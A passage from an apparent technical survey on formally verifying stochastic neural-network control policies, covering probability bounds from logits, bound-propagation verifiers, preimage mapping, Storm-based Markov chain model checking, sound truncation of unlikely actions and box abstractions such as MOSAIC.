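A policy whose gap is 2 everywhere in the region passes the query but still draws the unsafe action about 12% of the time. Reducing that probability to $10^{-6}$ requires a gap of 13.8, but policies with either gap pass because the query depends only on the ranking of the logits. Multiplying every logit of the first policy by 7 keeps the ranking the same but widens the gap to 14, which reduces the probability of the unsafe action to less than one in a million.

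The simplest remedy is to require a larger gap. The condition $z_{\text{safe}}(x)-z_a(x)\ge 13.8$ is still linear in the logits, so existing verifiers can check it. The required gap grows slightly with the number of unsafe actions. If each of $n$ unsafe actions has a logit at least $g$ below that of the safe action, their combined probability is at most $n/(n+e^g)$, so with eight unsafe actions, a limit of $10^{-6}$ requires a gap of about 15.9.

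### Gaussian policies

For a Gaussian policy, the corresponding standard query is whether the mean action stays within its safe limits. This too is a weak condition, because a mean exactly at the limit satisfies it even though half of all draws exceed the limit. About one draw in 740 exceeds a limit 3 standard deviations from the mean, and about one in a million exceeds a limit 4.75 standard deviations away. These probabilities double if there is a second limit at the same distance on the other side of the mean.

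To cover a region, the verifier needs the highest mean $\mu_{\max}$ and the largest standard deviation $\sigma_{\max}$ that the network can output there. If the upper limit $L$ is above $\mu_{\max}$, then for every input in the region

$$\Pr(a>L\mid x)\le 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{L-\mu_{\max}}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$. Suppose steering more than 8 degrees to the left is dangerous and the standard deviation is 1.5 degrees. With the mean straight ahead, the probability of a dangerous draw is about $4.8\times10^{-8}$. If the verifier can only prove that the mean is at most 1 degree to the left, the bound rises to $1.5\times10^{-6}$, about 30 times higher. Small errors in the bounds on a network's output therefore matter much more for rare actions than for the question of which action is most likely.

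### From logit bounds to probability bounds

Requiring a fixed gap gives a yes-or-no answer. Often it is more useful to know how probable an unsafe action can become within the region. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, note that most verification research stopped at the scores before softmax and paid little attention to the probabilities themselves. Their derivation starts by dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_a}$:

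$$\pi(a|x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{b\ne a}e^{z_b-z_a}}$$

In this form it is easy to see that the probability of an action rises with its own logit and falls as any other logit rises. Suppose a verifier has proved that each logit $z_b$ lies between $l_b$ and $u_b$ throughout the region. The probability of action $a$ is then highest when its own logit is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. It is lowest in the opposite case:

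$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{b\ne a}e^{u_b-l_a}}\;\le\;\pi(a|x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\sum_{b\ne a}e^{l_b-u_a}}$$

Consider a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Over the region, the logit of *brake* lies in $[2,3]$, that of *coast* in $[0,1]$ and that of *accelerate* in $[-4,-2]$. The upper bound for *accelerate* is

$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{2}+e^{0}}\approx 0.016$$

and the lower bound is

$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{3}+e^{1}}\approx 0.0008$$

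The car passes the standard query because the lowest logit of *brake* in the region is above the highest logit of either alternative. It may still accelerate towards the stopped vehicle in up to 1.6% of its decisions there.

These bounds are sound but can be loose, because *accelerate* may never have its highest logit at the same input where both other actions have their lowest. Wei and colleagues' bounds therefore use the differences between logits, which a verifier can sometimes bound more tightly than the logits themselves. The intervals above imply only that the logit for *brake* is at least 4 above that for *accelerate*, and the logit for *coast* at least 2 above it. If the verifier can prove differences of at least 5 and 3, the upper bound falls from 0.016 to 0.006.

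For a rare action, the upper bound on its probability is roughly proportional to $e^{-g}$, where $g$ is the verifier's proven lower bound on the logit gap. Underestimating the gap by 1 therefore multiplies the probability bound by about 2.7. If the verifier underestimates the gap by 7, an action with a true probability of $10^{-6}$ gets a bound of about $10^{-3}$.

Wei and colleagues also derive curved bounds that track how the probability changes with the logits. These bounds are useful when the probabilities are inputs to a further calculation, such as an average over several networks.

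### How verifiers obtain the logit bounds

Most verifiers assume that the network has linear layers separated by simple nonlinear functions, usually the ReLU, which outputs $\max(h,0)$ for an input $h$. The crudest way to bound the logits is interval propagation, which starts from the limits on the inputs and calculates lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value, layer by layer. These bounds are loose because the calculation ignores that all the neurons respond to the same input.

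Linear relaxation retains part of that connection. Suppose the input $h$ of a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l\ge0$ the ReLU simply outputs $h$, and if $u\le0$ it outputs zero, so in both cases it is already linear. Otherwise, two straight lines enclose it:

$$\alpha h\;\le\;\max(h,0)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(h-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

Replacing the ReLUs with these lines, from the output back to the input, gives linear lower and upper bounds on each logit in terms of the network's input. Minimizing or maximizing a linear function over a box is easy, because each input is set to one end of its range according to the sign of its coefficient.

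Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, whose output ranges from −33 to 18.9 over their test region. Interval propagation bounds the output between −56 and 32, while CROWN, a widely used form of linear relaxation, bounds it between −42 and 24.3. CROWN's lower bound is much tighter than interval propagation's but is still 9 below the true minimum. An error of that size in a logit gap would multiply the bound on a rare action's probability by about 8,000.

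Branch-and-bound reduces the error by splitting the region and bounding each part separately. A verifier can cut the box in two or split it by whether the input to a particular ReLU is positive or negative. In the braking example, suppose one half of the region has logit intervals of $[2,2.5]$ for *brake*, $[0,0.5]$ for *coast* and $[-4,-3]$ for *accelerate*, and the other has $[2.5,3]$, $[0.5,1]$ and $[-3,-2]$. The upper bounds on the probability of *accelerate* are then 0.006 and 0.0097. The larger bound, 0.0097, holds for the whole region and replaces the earlier 0.016.

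Splitting can continue until the bound is low enough or the verifier finds an input that exceeds the limit. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially with the size of the network, because the problem is NP-hard. Other verifiers encode the network exactly as a mixed-integer program, but the survey reports that bound-propagation tools consistently outperform exact solvers as the number of queries about reinforcement-learning policies grows.

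### When the inputs are random

The bounds so far apply to the worst input in the region. If sensor noise has a known distribution, that input may be extremely improbable, and it makes sense to calculate how often the network receives a bad one. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, showed how to do this at almost no extra cost. Linear relaxation already supplies a function $A\cdot x+d$ that lies below the gap between two logits. When $x$ is random, this function is a weighted sum of random inputs, whose distribution is much easier to handle than the network's. If the noise on each input is independent, symmetric and at most $\varepsilon$ in size, then

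$$\Pr(\text{gap}\le c)\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{(m-c)^2}{2\varepsilon^2\lVert A\rVert^2}\right)$$

where $m$ is the value of the linear function at the noise-free input, $\lVert A\rVert$ is the length of the vector of weights, and $c$ is any threshold below $m$.

Weng and colleagues tested PROVEN on image classifiers with $c=0$, certifying that the top class would stay the same with probability at least 99.99%. On ReLU networks, it certified noise 11% to 79% larger than CROWN's worst-case analysis did.

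For a stochastic policy with two actions, we can set $c$ to 13.8 instead. The policy draws the unsafe action with probability at most $10^{-6}$ when the gap exceeds 13.8, and with probability at most 1 otherwise. The total is therefore at most

$$\Pr(\text{gap}\le13.8)+10^{-6}$$

With a 99.99% certificate, this comes to about $10^{-4}$, nearly all of it from the 0.01% of inputs it does not cover. Under the formula above, covering all but one input in a million requires only a modest increase in the distance $m-c$, from about 4.3 to about 5.3 times $\varepsilon\lVert A\rVert$.

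Gaussian noise is harder to handle because it is unbounded, while the linear bounds hold only inside the chosen region. Weng and colleagues limit the variance so that 99.7% of the noise falls inside the region. This is reasonable for approximate robustness figures, but the remaining 0.3% is 3,000 times a target of $10^{-6}$. A sound bound has to add that 0.3% to the result or use a much larger region.

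PT-LiRPA, which Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli propose, also involves probability, but the randomness is in the analysis. It samples inputs uniformly from the region and records the lowest and highest value at each neuron. These ranges are narrower than those from interval propagation, so the relaxation is tighter. On the small example network, the lower bound improves from −42 to −34.4. However, inputs that the method did not sample may produce values outside the recorded ranges.

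The weaker of PT-LiRPA's two guarantees allows for such exceptions. With a chosen confidence, the final bounds hold for at least a fraction $R$ of the region's volume. For a network of 300 neurons and 99% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 3 billion samples per neuron to leave out at most a millionth of the volume, whereas the main experiments used 350,000.

The stronger guarantee covers every input in the region. To provide it, the method widens each range by an amount extrapolated from the distances between the most extreme samples. This extrapolation assumes that the tail of the distribution has a particular shape, and its theory is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. When the extrapolation was applied directly to the output of a small network, the estimated range ended at 18.83, just short of the true maximum. The full method avoided this error on that network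 because linear relaxation added extra margin.

PT-LiRPA helps most with difficult queries. On two image-recognition benchmarks from a verification competition, a leading CROWN-based verifier left 8 of 96 queries undecided. With PT-LiRPA, it decided all of them in less than a third of the time, at a stated confidence of at least 99%. The algorithm returns only "robust" or "not robust" and a confidence level for that verdict, although the survey describes it as bounding the probability of unsafe actions. If an engineer checks 1,000 regions at 99% confidence each, the guarantee allows up to ten wrong verdicts on average.

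A more direct approach is to calculate how much of the input distribution is safe. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, and use CROWN to try to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The probability that a Gaussian input falls in a box is easy to calculate. Adding up the probabilities of the safe boxes gives a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and subtracting those of the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper bound. The algorithm repeatedly splits the undecided box with the highest probability, using sampled points to place the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

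Li and colleagues tested the method on nine networks from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The narrowest interval, from 0.9847 to 1.0000, took 47 seconds to compute, and the widest had a width of 0.076. On controllers for landing a rocket, the widths ranged from 0.079 to 0.65. All of these intervals were narrower than those from the earlier method ProbStar, but even the narrowest one only limits the probability of an unsafe output to at most 1.5%, which is 15,000 times a target of $10^{-6}$.

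The method also replaces the unlimited input space with a bounded one that contains, for example, 99.999% of the probability. The remaining probability counts as undecided, so the final interval is still valid but can stay about $10^{-5}$ wide however long the algorithm runs.

We can adapt the boxes to stochastic policies by using the softmax bound in place of the safe-or-unsafe verdict. If the unsafe action has a probability of at most $\bar p_i$ everywhere in box $H_i$, then

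$$\Pr(\text{unsafe action})\le\sum_i\Pr(x\in H_i)\,\bar p_i+\Pr(x\text{ is outside every box})$$

An undecided box then need not count as entirely unsafe. Suppose boxes with a total probability of 0.99 have a bound of $10^{-7}$, and other boxes with a bound of $10^{-4}$ cover all but $10^{-5}$ of the remaining probability. If inputs outside the boxes count as entirely unsafe, the total is about $1.1\times10^{-5}$, of which those inputs contribute $10^{-5}$.

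### Mapping the unsafe inputs

A verifier's counterexample is a single bad input, which does not show whether that input is isolated or part of a large region where the policy behaves badly. Enumeration methods try to describe all the inputs that lead to a given kind of output, a set known as the preimage. Engineers can use this description to collect more training data from the bad regions or to decide when a backup controller should take over.

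Exact enumeration is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) therefore uses linear relaxation and repeated splitting to compute approximations with guarantees. Its inner approximation contains only inputs in the preimage, while its outer approximation contains all of them and possibly others. The outer approximation is more useful for safety, because any input outside an outer approximation of the unsafe inputs is safe.

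PREMAP accepts any set of outputs defined by linear conditions. For a stochastic policy with two actions, it can therefore map every input where the unsafe action has a probability above $10^{-6}$, meaning that the safe action's logit minus the unsafe action's is below 13.8. Mapping only the inputs where the unsafe action scores highest would leave out most of these.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, give up certainty to gain speed. Their method, RF-ProVe, labels random inputs by running the network and trains many shallow decision trees on them. Each tree cuts the input space into boxes. RF-ProVe picks out the boxes whose samples all belong to the preimage and, where a box contains too few samples, draws $n$ new ones from it. It keeps the box only if they all belong too. If less than a fraction $R$ of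 a box belonged, this would happen with probability below $R^n$. To keep that probability below $\delta$, the method needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln R}$$

With $R=0.995$ and $\delta=0.001$, this is about 1,380 samples per box.

The 2026 survey reproduces the results for Dubin's rejoin, a task in which an aircraft joins another in formation. Coverage is the share of the preimage that the method found, and error is the share of the returned volume that lies outside the preimage. The table also includes ε-ProVe, an earlier sampling method, and adds the number of boxes from the original paper.

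| Method | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Only RF-ProVe reached the target of 90% coverage, and it took a tenth of PREMAP's time. The survey describes the figures as coverage of the unsafe preimage, but the property in the original experiment was that certain actions score highest, and the experiment did not mark those actions as dangerous. The figures therefore measure how well each method maps the states where an action scores highest, whether or not the action is safe there.

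An error of 0.3% does little harm if the map is used to choose where to collect more training data. It matters more if the map is used to decide where the policy is safe to use, because 0.3% of the volume marked safe is unsafe. If inputs were spread evenly over that volume, about three in a thousand would be wrongly approved, which is 3,000 times as many as a limit of $10^{-6}$ allows. Reducing the permitted error from 0.5% to $10^{-6}$ would take about 6.9 million samples per box.

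The confidence level set by $\delta$ applies to each box separately. If RF-ProVe tests 136 boxes with a $\delta$ of 0.001, the union bound guarantees only that the chance of accepting any box with more than the permitted error is at most 13.6%. Dividing $\delta$ by 136 lowers this bound to 0.1% and adds only about 1,000 samples per box, far fewer than reducing the permitted error would add.

If a map covers 90% of the volume of unsafe inputs, an input outside it may still be unsafe. The missing 10% may be a thin layer around mapped regions, or it may include a separate region that nobody knows about.

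### Volume, visits and draws

All these percentages describe volume. Zhang and colleagues, for example, define a quantitative property as the proportion of a region's volume for which the network gives the required output. For a stochastic policy, the risk of an unsafe action instead depends on how often the system visits a region and how likely the policy is to draw the action there. If the regions do not overlap, the probability of an unsafe action at a given decision is

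$$\sum_i \Pr(\text{the system is in region } i)\times\Pr(\text{unsafe action}\mid\text{region } i)$$

This formula does not include a region's volume, so a small region can add more risk than a large one. Suppose a warehouse robot's policy sometimes draws unsafe actions in two regions. The first takes up 1% of the input space, but its combinations of speed and position occur only once in 10 million decisions. The policy draws an unsafe action there 30% of the time, so the region adds $3\times10^{-8}$ to the risk per decision. The second takes up a millionth of the input space but covers a doorway, where the robot makes 2% of its decisions. The policy draws an unsafe action there one time in a thousand, which adds $2\times10^{-5}$. The doorway region adds nearly 700 times as much risk as the first region, although it is 10,000 times smaller.

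A check of which action scores highest could easily miss the doorway, because the unsafe action is never the most likely one there. An enumeration method that ranks regions by volume would rank the doorway last.

The network's weights determine the probability of an unsafe action in each region, and the methods above can bound it. How often the system visits the region also depends on the starting state, the environment and all the policy's earlier decisions, so a robot running the same network can pass through the doorway constantly in one warehouse and never in another. Retraining can change how often the robot visits the doorway without changing how it behaves there, for instance if it learns a new route.

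One can avoid estimating how often the system visits each state by taking the largest unsafe-action probability over every input it might receive. For the robot, this maximum is at least 0.3 because of combinations of speed and position that it almost never encounters. A useful figure therefore requires a model of how the system moves from one state to the next.

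## Computing the failure probability when states and actions are finite

When a system has finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities, a program can run the network on every state the policy can reach. It can then use the results to build the complete induced Markov chain and compute the failure probability.

### From the policy to the chain

Gross and Spieker's method takes as input an MDP written in the PRISM modelling language, a trained policy, and a PCTL formula describing the event of interest. From the start state, it runs the policy network to get the action probabilities, then adds every state that an action with nonzero probability can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. It then weights the environment's transitions by the action probabilities to produce a Markov chain, and passes the chain to Storm, an open-source model checker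 that computes the probability of the event.

Their example has four positions, A to D. From A, the action UP leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8, while DOWN leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. At A, the policy chooses UP with probability 0.3 and DOWN with probability 0.7. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability

$$0.2\times0.3=0.06$$

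From A, the system moves to C with probability $0.8\times0.3+0.4\times0.7=0.52$ and to D with probability $0.6\times0.7=0.42$. The first calculation has two terms because both actions can lead to C. The method leaves out a third action, NOP (do nothing), because its probability at A is zero. For a softmax policy, the method would have to keep all three actions.

The method needs only the network's outputs, and Storm doesn't take the network itself as input, so the number of layers and neurons does not matter. The tool *COOL-MC*, as described in its original 2022 paper, already built chains in this way but followed only the most likely action in each state. Gross and Spieker's contribution was to keep the other actions as well.

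### A worked example with a time limit

*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists basic questions that Storm can answer, such as whether the system reaches a target within 20 steps. A program can answer them with the recursion for $q_k(s)$, the probability of failure within $k$ decisions from state $s$. The recursion averages $q_{k-1}$ over the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities.

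Suppose a delivery robot in a corridor is either *clear* of people or *close* to someone, and can drive slowly or fast. When it is clear, driving slowly keeps it clear, and driving fast brings it close to someone half the time. When it is close, driving slowly gets it clear with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it close. Driving fast causes a collision half the time and otherwise leaves it close. The policy drives fast with probability 0.01 when clear and 0.02 when close. The chain's transition probabilities are then:

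| From | To *clear* | To *close* | To *collision* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *clear* | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0 |
| *close* | 0.784 | 0.206 | 0.01 |

Within one decision, the failure probability is 0 from *clear* and 0.01 from *close*. Within two decisions it is

$$q_2(\text{clear})=0.995\times0+0.005\times0.01=0.00005$$

$$q_2(\text{close})=0.784\times0+0.206\times0.01+0.01\times1=0.01206$$

and the third round gives

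$$q_3(\text{clear})=0.995\times0.00005+0.005\times0.01206\approx0.00011$$

After 100 rounds, the failure probability from *clear* is about 0.6%, and after 1,000 rounds about 6%.

Each round takes one multiplication per transition, so even large chains are quick to solve. A chain with 900,000 transitions and a horizon of 100 needs about 90 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

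### The experiments

Gross and Spieker trained policies for three small environments. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a climber avoids falling objects. In Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. For each property, they analysed the policy that always takes the most likely action, the stochastic policy, and the unrestricted MDP, in which any action is possible at every step.

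| Property | Model | States | Transitions | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Freeway: crosses the road | Most-likely-action | 123 | 340 | 0.7 | 2.5 s |
| | Stochastic | 496 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 11 s |
| | Unrestricted MDP | 496 | 2,800 | 1.0 | 0.06 s |
| Freeway: turns back to the start | Most-likely-action | 21 | 36 | 1.0 | 0.5 s |
| | Stochastic | 272 | 1,120 | 1.0 | 6 s |
| | Unrestricted MDP | 272 | 1,552 | 1.0 | 0.07 s |
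| Crazy Climber: collides | Most-likely-action | 8,192 | 32,768 | 0.0 | 146 s |
| | Stochastic | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1.0 | 1,313 s |
| | Unrestricted MDP | 40,960 | 385,024 | 1.0 | 0.4 s |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | Most-likely-action | 625 | 8,698 | 0.84 | 1.5 s |
| | Stochastic | 15,625 | 892,165 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |
| | Unrestricted MDP | 15,625 | 1,529,185 | 1.0 | 2.0 s |

A small recurring risk is enough to produce the alarming Crazy Climber result, because that result has no time limit. Without a time limit, the delivery robot's failure probability is also 0 if it always takes its most likely action and 1 if it samples. If further training made the sampling robot drive fast only a thousandth as often in both states, its probability of failing within 100 decisions would drop from 0.6% to about six in a billion, but its probability of ever failing would still be 1.

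In a finite chain, the probability of eventually failing is exactly 1 whenever every reachable state has some path to failure, however improbable. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) describes how model checkers identify such states from the graph of possible transitions, without using the probabilities. In a given environment, all softmax policies produce the same graph, because they all give every action a nonzero probability. If the 1.0 for Crazy Climber is exact and not rounded, every softmax policy for that game would therefore get the same result, however well trained. The 1.0 does show that the most-likely-action check missed a real possibility of collision. Measuring how serious this is would require the collision probability over a limited period, such as the length of a typical game, which Storm could compute from the same chain.

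Avoidance does have a time limit, and there the two policies' results agree to two decimal places, although the policies behave very differently. The state counts fit a 5-by-5 grid, on which two obstacles can occupy $25^2=625$ combinations of positions, and two obstacles and an agent can occupy $25^3=15{,}625$. The most-likely-action policy may therefore keep the agent in one cell, while the stochastic policy moves it all over the grid. Results that agree to two decimal places can also differ by nearly 0.01, which is 10,000 times a failure limit of $10^{-6}$. These experiments show that the method works on trained networks, but they do not test it on a policy that fails rarely.

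The unrestricted MDP gives the worst case for collisions but the best case for crossing the road. Its crossing probability of 1.0 would overstate the performance of a policy that fails to cross 30% of the time.

### Growth of the state space

In every experiment, the stochastic policies reached exactly as many states as the unrestricted MDP. Building only the states a policy can reach, a method meant to save memory, therefore did not reduce the number of states. The resulting Markov chain had fewer transitions than the MDP because it merges actions that lead to the same next state.

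Most of the time goes into building the chain. Storm built and checked the unrestricted Crazy Climber model in 0.4 seconds. The version with the stochastic policy has the same states but took 1,313 seconds, or about 32 milliseconds per state. Gross and Spieker report that model checking took a negligible share of the time and suggest improving the building process.

Memory would still limit the size of the model even if building it were faster. In the grid world, each of the three moving objects can be in any of $n^2$ cells, so an $n$-by-$n$ grid has $n^6$ states. That is 15,625 for a 5-by-5 grid and a million for a 10-by-10 grid. A fourth object on the larger grid would raise the number to 100 million. In the *COOL-MC* experiments, run on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm could not handle the 10-by-10 model with all actions included, which had about 119 million transitions. Keeping only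 one action per state reduced these to 29 million, and Storm could then check the resulting chain. At 12 by 12, even the chain with one action per state was too large.

Model checkers can shrink some models by merging states that behave identically, a technique called bisimulation minimization. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) use it in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* to remove 95% of the states in a model of a children's board game. The technique is likely to help much less with a neural policy, because the network usually gives slightly different action probabilities in every state, and states with different probabilities can rarely be merged exactly.

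### Numerical errors

Storm's usual algorithms have limited precision, although its answers are often described as exact. For questions without a time limit, the standard algorithm is value iteration, which starts with a probability of zero in every non-failure state and repeats the recursion until the values hardly change. Hartmanns explains that small changes between iterations do not guarantee a small error. Because the values rise from zero, stopping too early understates the failure probability.

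For the better-trained delivery robot, a program that relied only on this rule and stopped once no value changed by more than $10^{-6}$ would stop after three rounds and report a failure probability of about $10^{-10}$ from *clear*. The true value without a time limit is 1. Checking the graph first would catch this error, but not if the robot could also reach a safe final state. Volk and colleagues give $10^{-6}$ as Storm's default precision. If that precision refers to absolute error, it is too coarse for a failure limit of $10^{-7}$.

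Interval iteration avoids stopping too early by computing a second series of values, which starts at 1 and falls, until the two series nearly meet. Rounding can still cause errors. Hartmanns tested a small chain in which the probability of the event was $\tfrac12+10^{-18}$ and the requirement was at most $\tfrac12$. Storm 1.6.4 wrongly reported that the chain met the requirement, even with its "sound" option. It gave the correct result only when using exact fractions, which are practical only for fairly small models.

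With a time limit, the recursion runs for exactly $k$ rounds, so there is no need to decide when to stop. The recursion also only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers, so rounding normally changes even a very small result by only a tiny fraction of its value. Computing the probability of survival and subtracting it from 1 is riskier, because double-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish $1-10^{-17}$ from 1.

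### Dropping unlikely actions safely

Dropping actions with very small probabilities shrinks the chain, but rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 can then make the result badly wrong. For the two-state car, dropping *overtake* and rescaling lowers the computed failure probability over 1,000 decisions from 9.5% to zero.

A similar problem arises with language models, which choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of thousands. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) keep only the most likely tokens at each step, for example enough to cover 90% of the probability, and send the remaining probability to a terminal state. They do not rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep, and their results are exact for the truncated process. But if each step keeps 90%, only about 35% of the probability remains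 after ten tokens, and the result omits any harmful text in the other 65%.

The calculation becomes sound if we treat every dropped action as an immediate failure. Let $d(s)$ be the total probability of the actions dropped in state $s$, and leave the other action probabilities unchanged. The failure probability $u_k(s)$ of the smaller chain is 1 in a failure state. In any other state, $u_0(s)=0$ and

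$$u_k(s)=d(s)+\sum_{a\ \text{kept}}\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,u_{k-1}(s')$$

To compare it with the true value, imagine running both chains with the same random draws. They move together until the policy draws a dropped action, at which point the smaller chain fails. It therefore fails in every run in which the original fails, and $u_k(s)$ is never too low. It fails unnecessarily only in runs that include a dropped action. If $d(s)$ is at most $\delta$ in every state, the probability of drawing one within $k$ decisions is at most $k\delta$, so

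$$q_k(s)\le u_k(s)\le q_k(s)+k\delta$$

With $k=100$ and a tolerated error of $10^{-6}$, one can drop actions with a total probability of at most $10^{-8}$ at each decision. If the policy has two actions, the dropped action's logit must be at least about 18.4 below the other's. The car overtakes with probability 0.001 per decision, so the same repair gives a sound but loose bound of 63% over 1,000 decisions. One can also drop unlikely transitions of the environment, as long as their probability counts towards $\delta$.

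Sending the dropped probability to a separate state makes it possible to bound the true failure probability from both sides. The probability of reaching a genuine failure state in the smaller chain is a lower bound, and adding the probability of reaching the separate state gives an upper bound. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, prove a bound of this kind for models that generate sequences. They also warn that finding no violation in the smaller chain does not rule one out.

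One of their test systems plans the steps for manufacturing a part. They dropped tokens with a probability below 0.5% and sequences whose total probability became very small. The best-trained version scored 100% on its accuracy test, and none of the sequences they kept put the steps in the wrong order. However, the dropped tokens and sequences held 2.6% of the probability on average, so the analysis only shows that the average probability of a wrong order is at most 2.6%. Lowering the 0.5% threshold to 0.01% still excluded about 1.9%, spread over many very unlikely alternatives. This is less of a problem for a controller with only a few actions, because it has fewer small probabilities to add up.

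The bound $k\delta$ assumes the largest permitted loss at every decision. The actual loss depends on how often the system visits each state, so one can drop more action probability in states it rarely reaches. If the expected number of visits to a state within the horizon is one in a million, dropping actions with a total probability of 1% there adds at most $10^{-8}$ to the loss. Spieker and colleagues use the same idea to refine a chain that is too coarse. They multiply the probability of reaching each dropped branch by the probability of taking it, restore the branches with the largest products, and repeat. On the best-trained planning model, five rounds reduced the median dropped probability from 2.7% to 2.1%.

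### Limits and later extensions

Gross and Spieker's method requires discrete states and actions, so it cannot directly handle a Gaussian steering policy or a speed that can take any real value. Rounding steering and speed to a grid changes the system and may change its failure probability.

The policy must also be memoryless, meaning that it chooses its action from the current state alone. A policy that uses the last few images can still meet this requirement if the state includes those images, but the chain grows. In Freeway, each state has about four successors, so including the last four images would turn 496 states into roughly 32,000. Recurrent networks are harder to handle because they carry a vector of real numbers from one decision to the next. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026)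 sample the internal states that occur when such a policy runs to estimate the probability of undesired behaviour with a statistical error bound.

Finally, someone has to supply the MDP. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* uses one derived from about 17,000 patient records, so the exact probabilities it computes describe that model and not necessarily future patients. Small errors in a model can change the results substantially. In Volk and colleagues' board game, the best possible chance of winning is 63% with a fair die, but it ranges from 43% to 80% if each face's probability can lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36.

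*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) extends the method to policies that run as circuits on a quantum computer, where measurement makes the choice of action random. The calculation uses the same weighted sum, but the action probabilities include a model of the hardware's noise. Without noise, a quantum policy crossed the road in Freeway with probability 0.621, compared with 0.7 for a conventional one. Both chains had 496 states. The results are exact only if the noise model is correct, and the method cannot represent noise that changes over time.

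Several other recent applications, including the sepsis study and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), in which a language model chooses the actions, analyse deterministic policies. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model writes the weights of a small policy network and uses Storm's results to correct them. In one run, editing the weights to match a set of optimal actions raised agreement with those actions to 98.4% but made the policy violate a fuel-reserve requirement. A round of feedback from Storm then fixed the violation. That network always takes the action with the highest output. If the software instead sampled from a softmax over the outputs, the verified result would no longer apply, and Storm would have to check a new chain that includes every action.

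## Bounding the failure probability over continuous states

A car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead can take any value within a range, so no program can visit every state and build the complete Markov chain. Verifiers instead divide the states into finitely many groups and, for each group, compute a bound on the failure probability that holds for every state in it.

### Why averaging over a group fails

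Computing the failure probability from a single start state is fairly easy if the environment is deterministic and the policy chooses from a short list of actions. With two actions, the system can be in at most $2^7=128$ different states after seven decisions, so a program can compute the probability exactly. Bacci and Parker point out in their work on MOSAIC that the difficulty comes from covering a whole region of start states, which contains infinitely many.

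An abstract state is a set of concrete states that the analysis treats as one, such as every gap between 10 and 12 metres combined with every speed between 26 and 27 metres per second. The states in a set behave similarly but not identically, and averaging their behaviour can make the computed probability too low or too high. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a small example, an MDP in which the highest achievable probability of reaching a certain state is 0.6. Merging two states by averaging lowers the computed value to 0.5, and merging a third state with them raises it to 1. A sound analysis therefore has to keep the whole range of behaviour in each set and assume the worst case.

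### MOSAIC and groups with a single action

MOSAIC (2020) bounds the failure probability for a deterministic policy whose commands sometimes fail to execute correctly. Its abstract states are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. To find out which actions the policy takes in a box, MOSAIC adds to the network a layer whose output is negative exactly where the policy picks a given action, and bounds that output over the box. If the upper bound is below zero, the policy always takes the action in the box, and if the lower bound is above zero, it never does. Otherwise, MOSAIC cuts the box in half and checks each half.

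Suppose a box covers gaps from 10 to 12 metres, and the policy brakes below 11 metres and coasts above. MOSAIC splits the box at 11 metres. If the brakes fail to respond to one command in a hundred, a car in the lower part moves with probability 0.99 to the box that braking leads to, and with probability 0.01 to the box that coasting leads to. A car in the upper part always coasts. The algorithm computes the new boxes with interval arithmetic, so they contain every state the car could reach.

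The result is an MDP in which each abstract state offers one choice per part. These choices are not actions of the policy. They represent the analyst's ignorance of where in the box the car is. Any abstract state that contains even one failure state counts as a failure. For the others, the bound $u_k$ on the failure probability within $k$ decisions is zero when $k=0$, and after that

$$u_k(\hat s)=\max_j\sum_{\hat s'}\hat P(\hat s,j,\hat s')\,u_{k-1}(\hat s')$$

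where $j$ ranges over the parts of the abstract state $\hat s$. Taking the maximum covers the car wherever it is.

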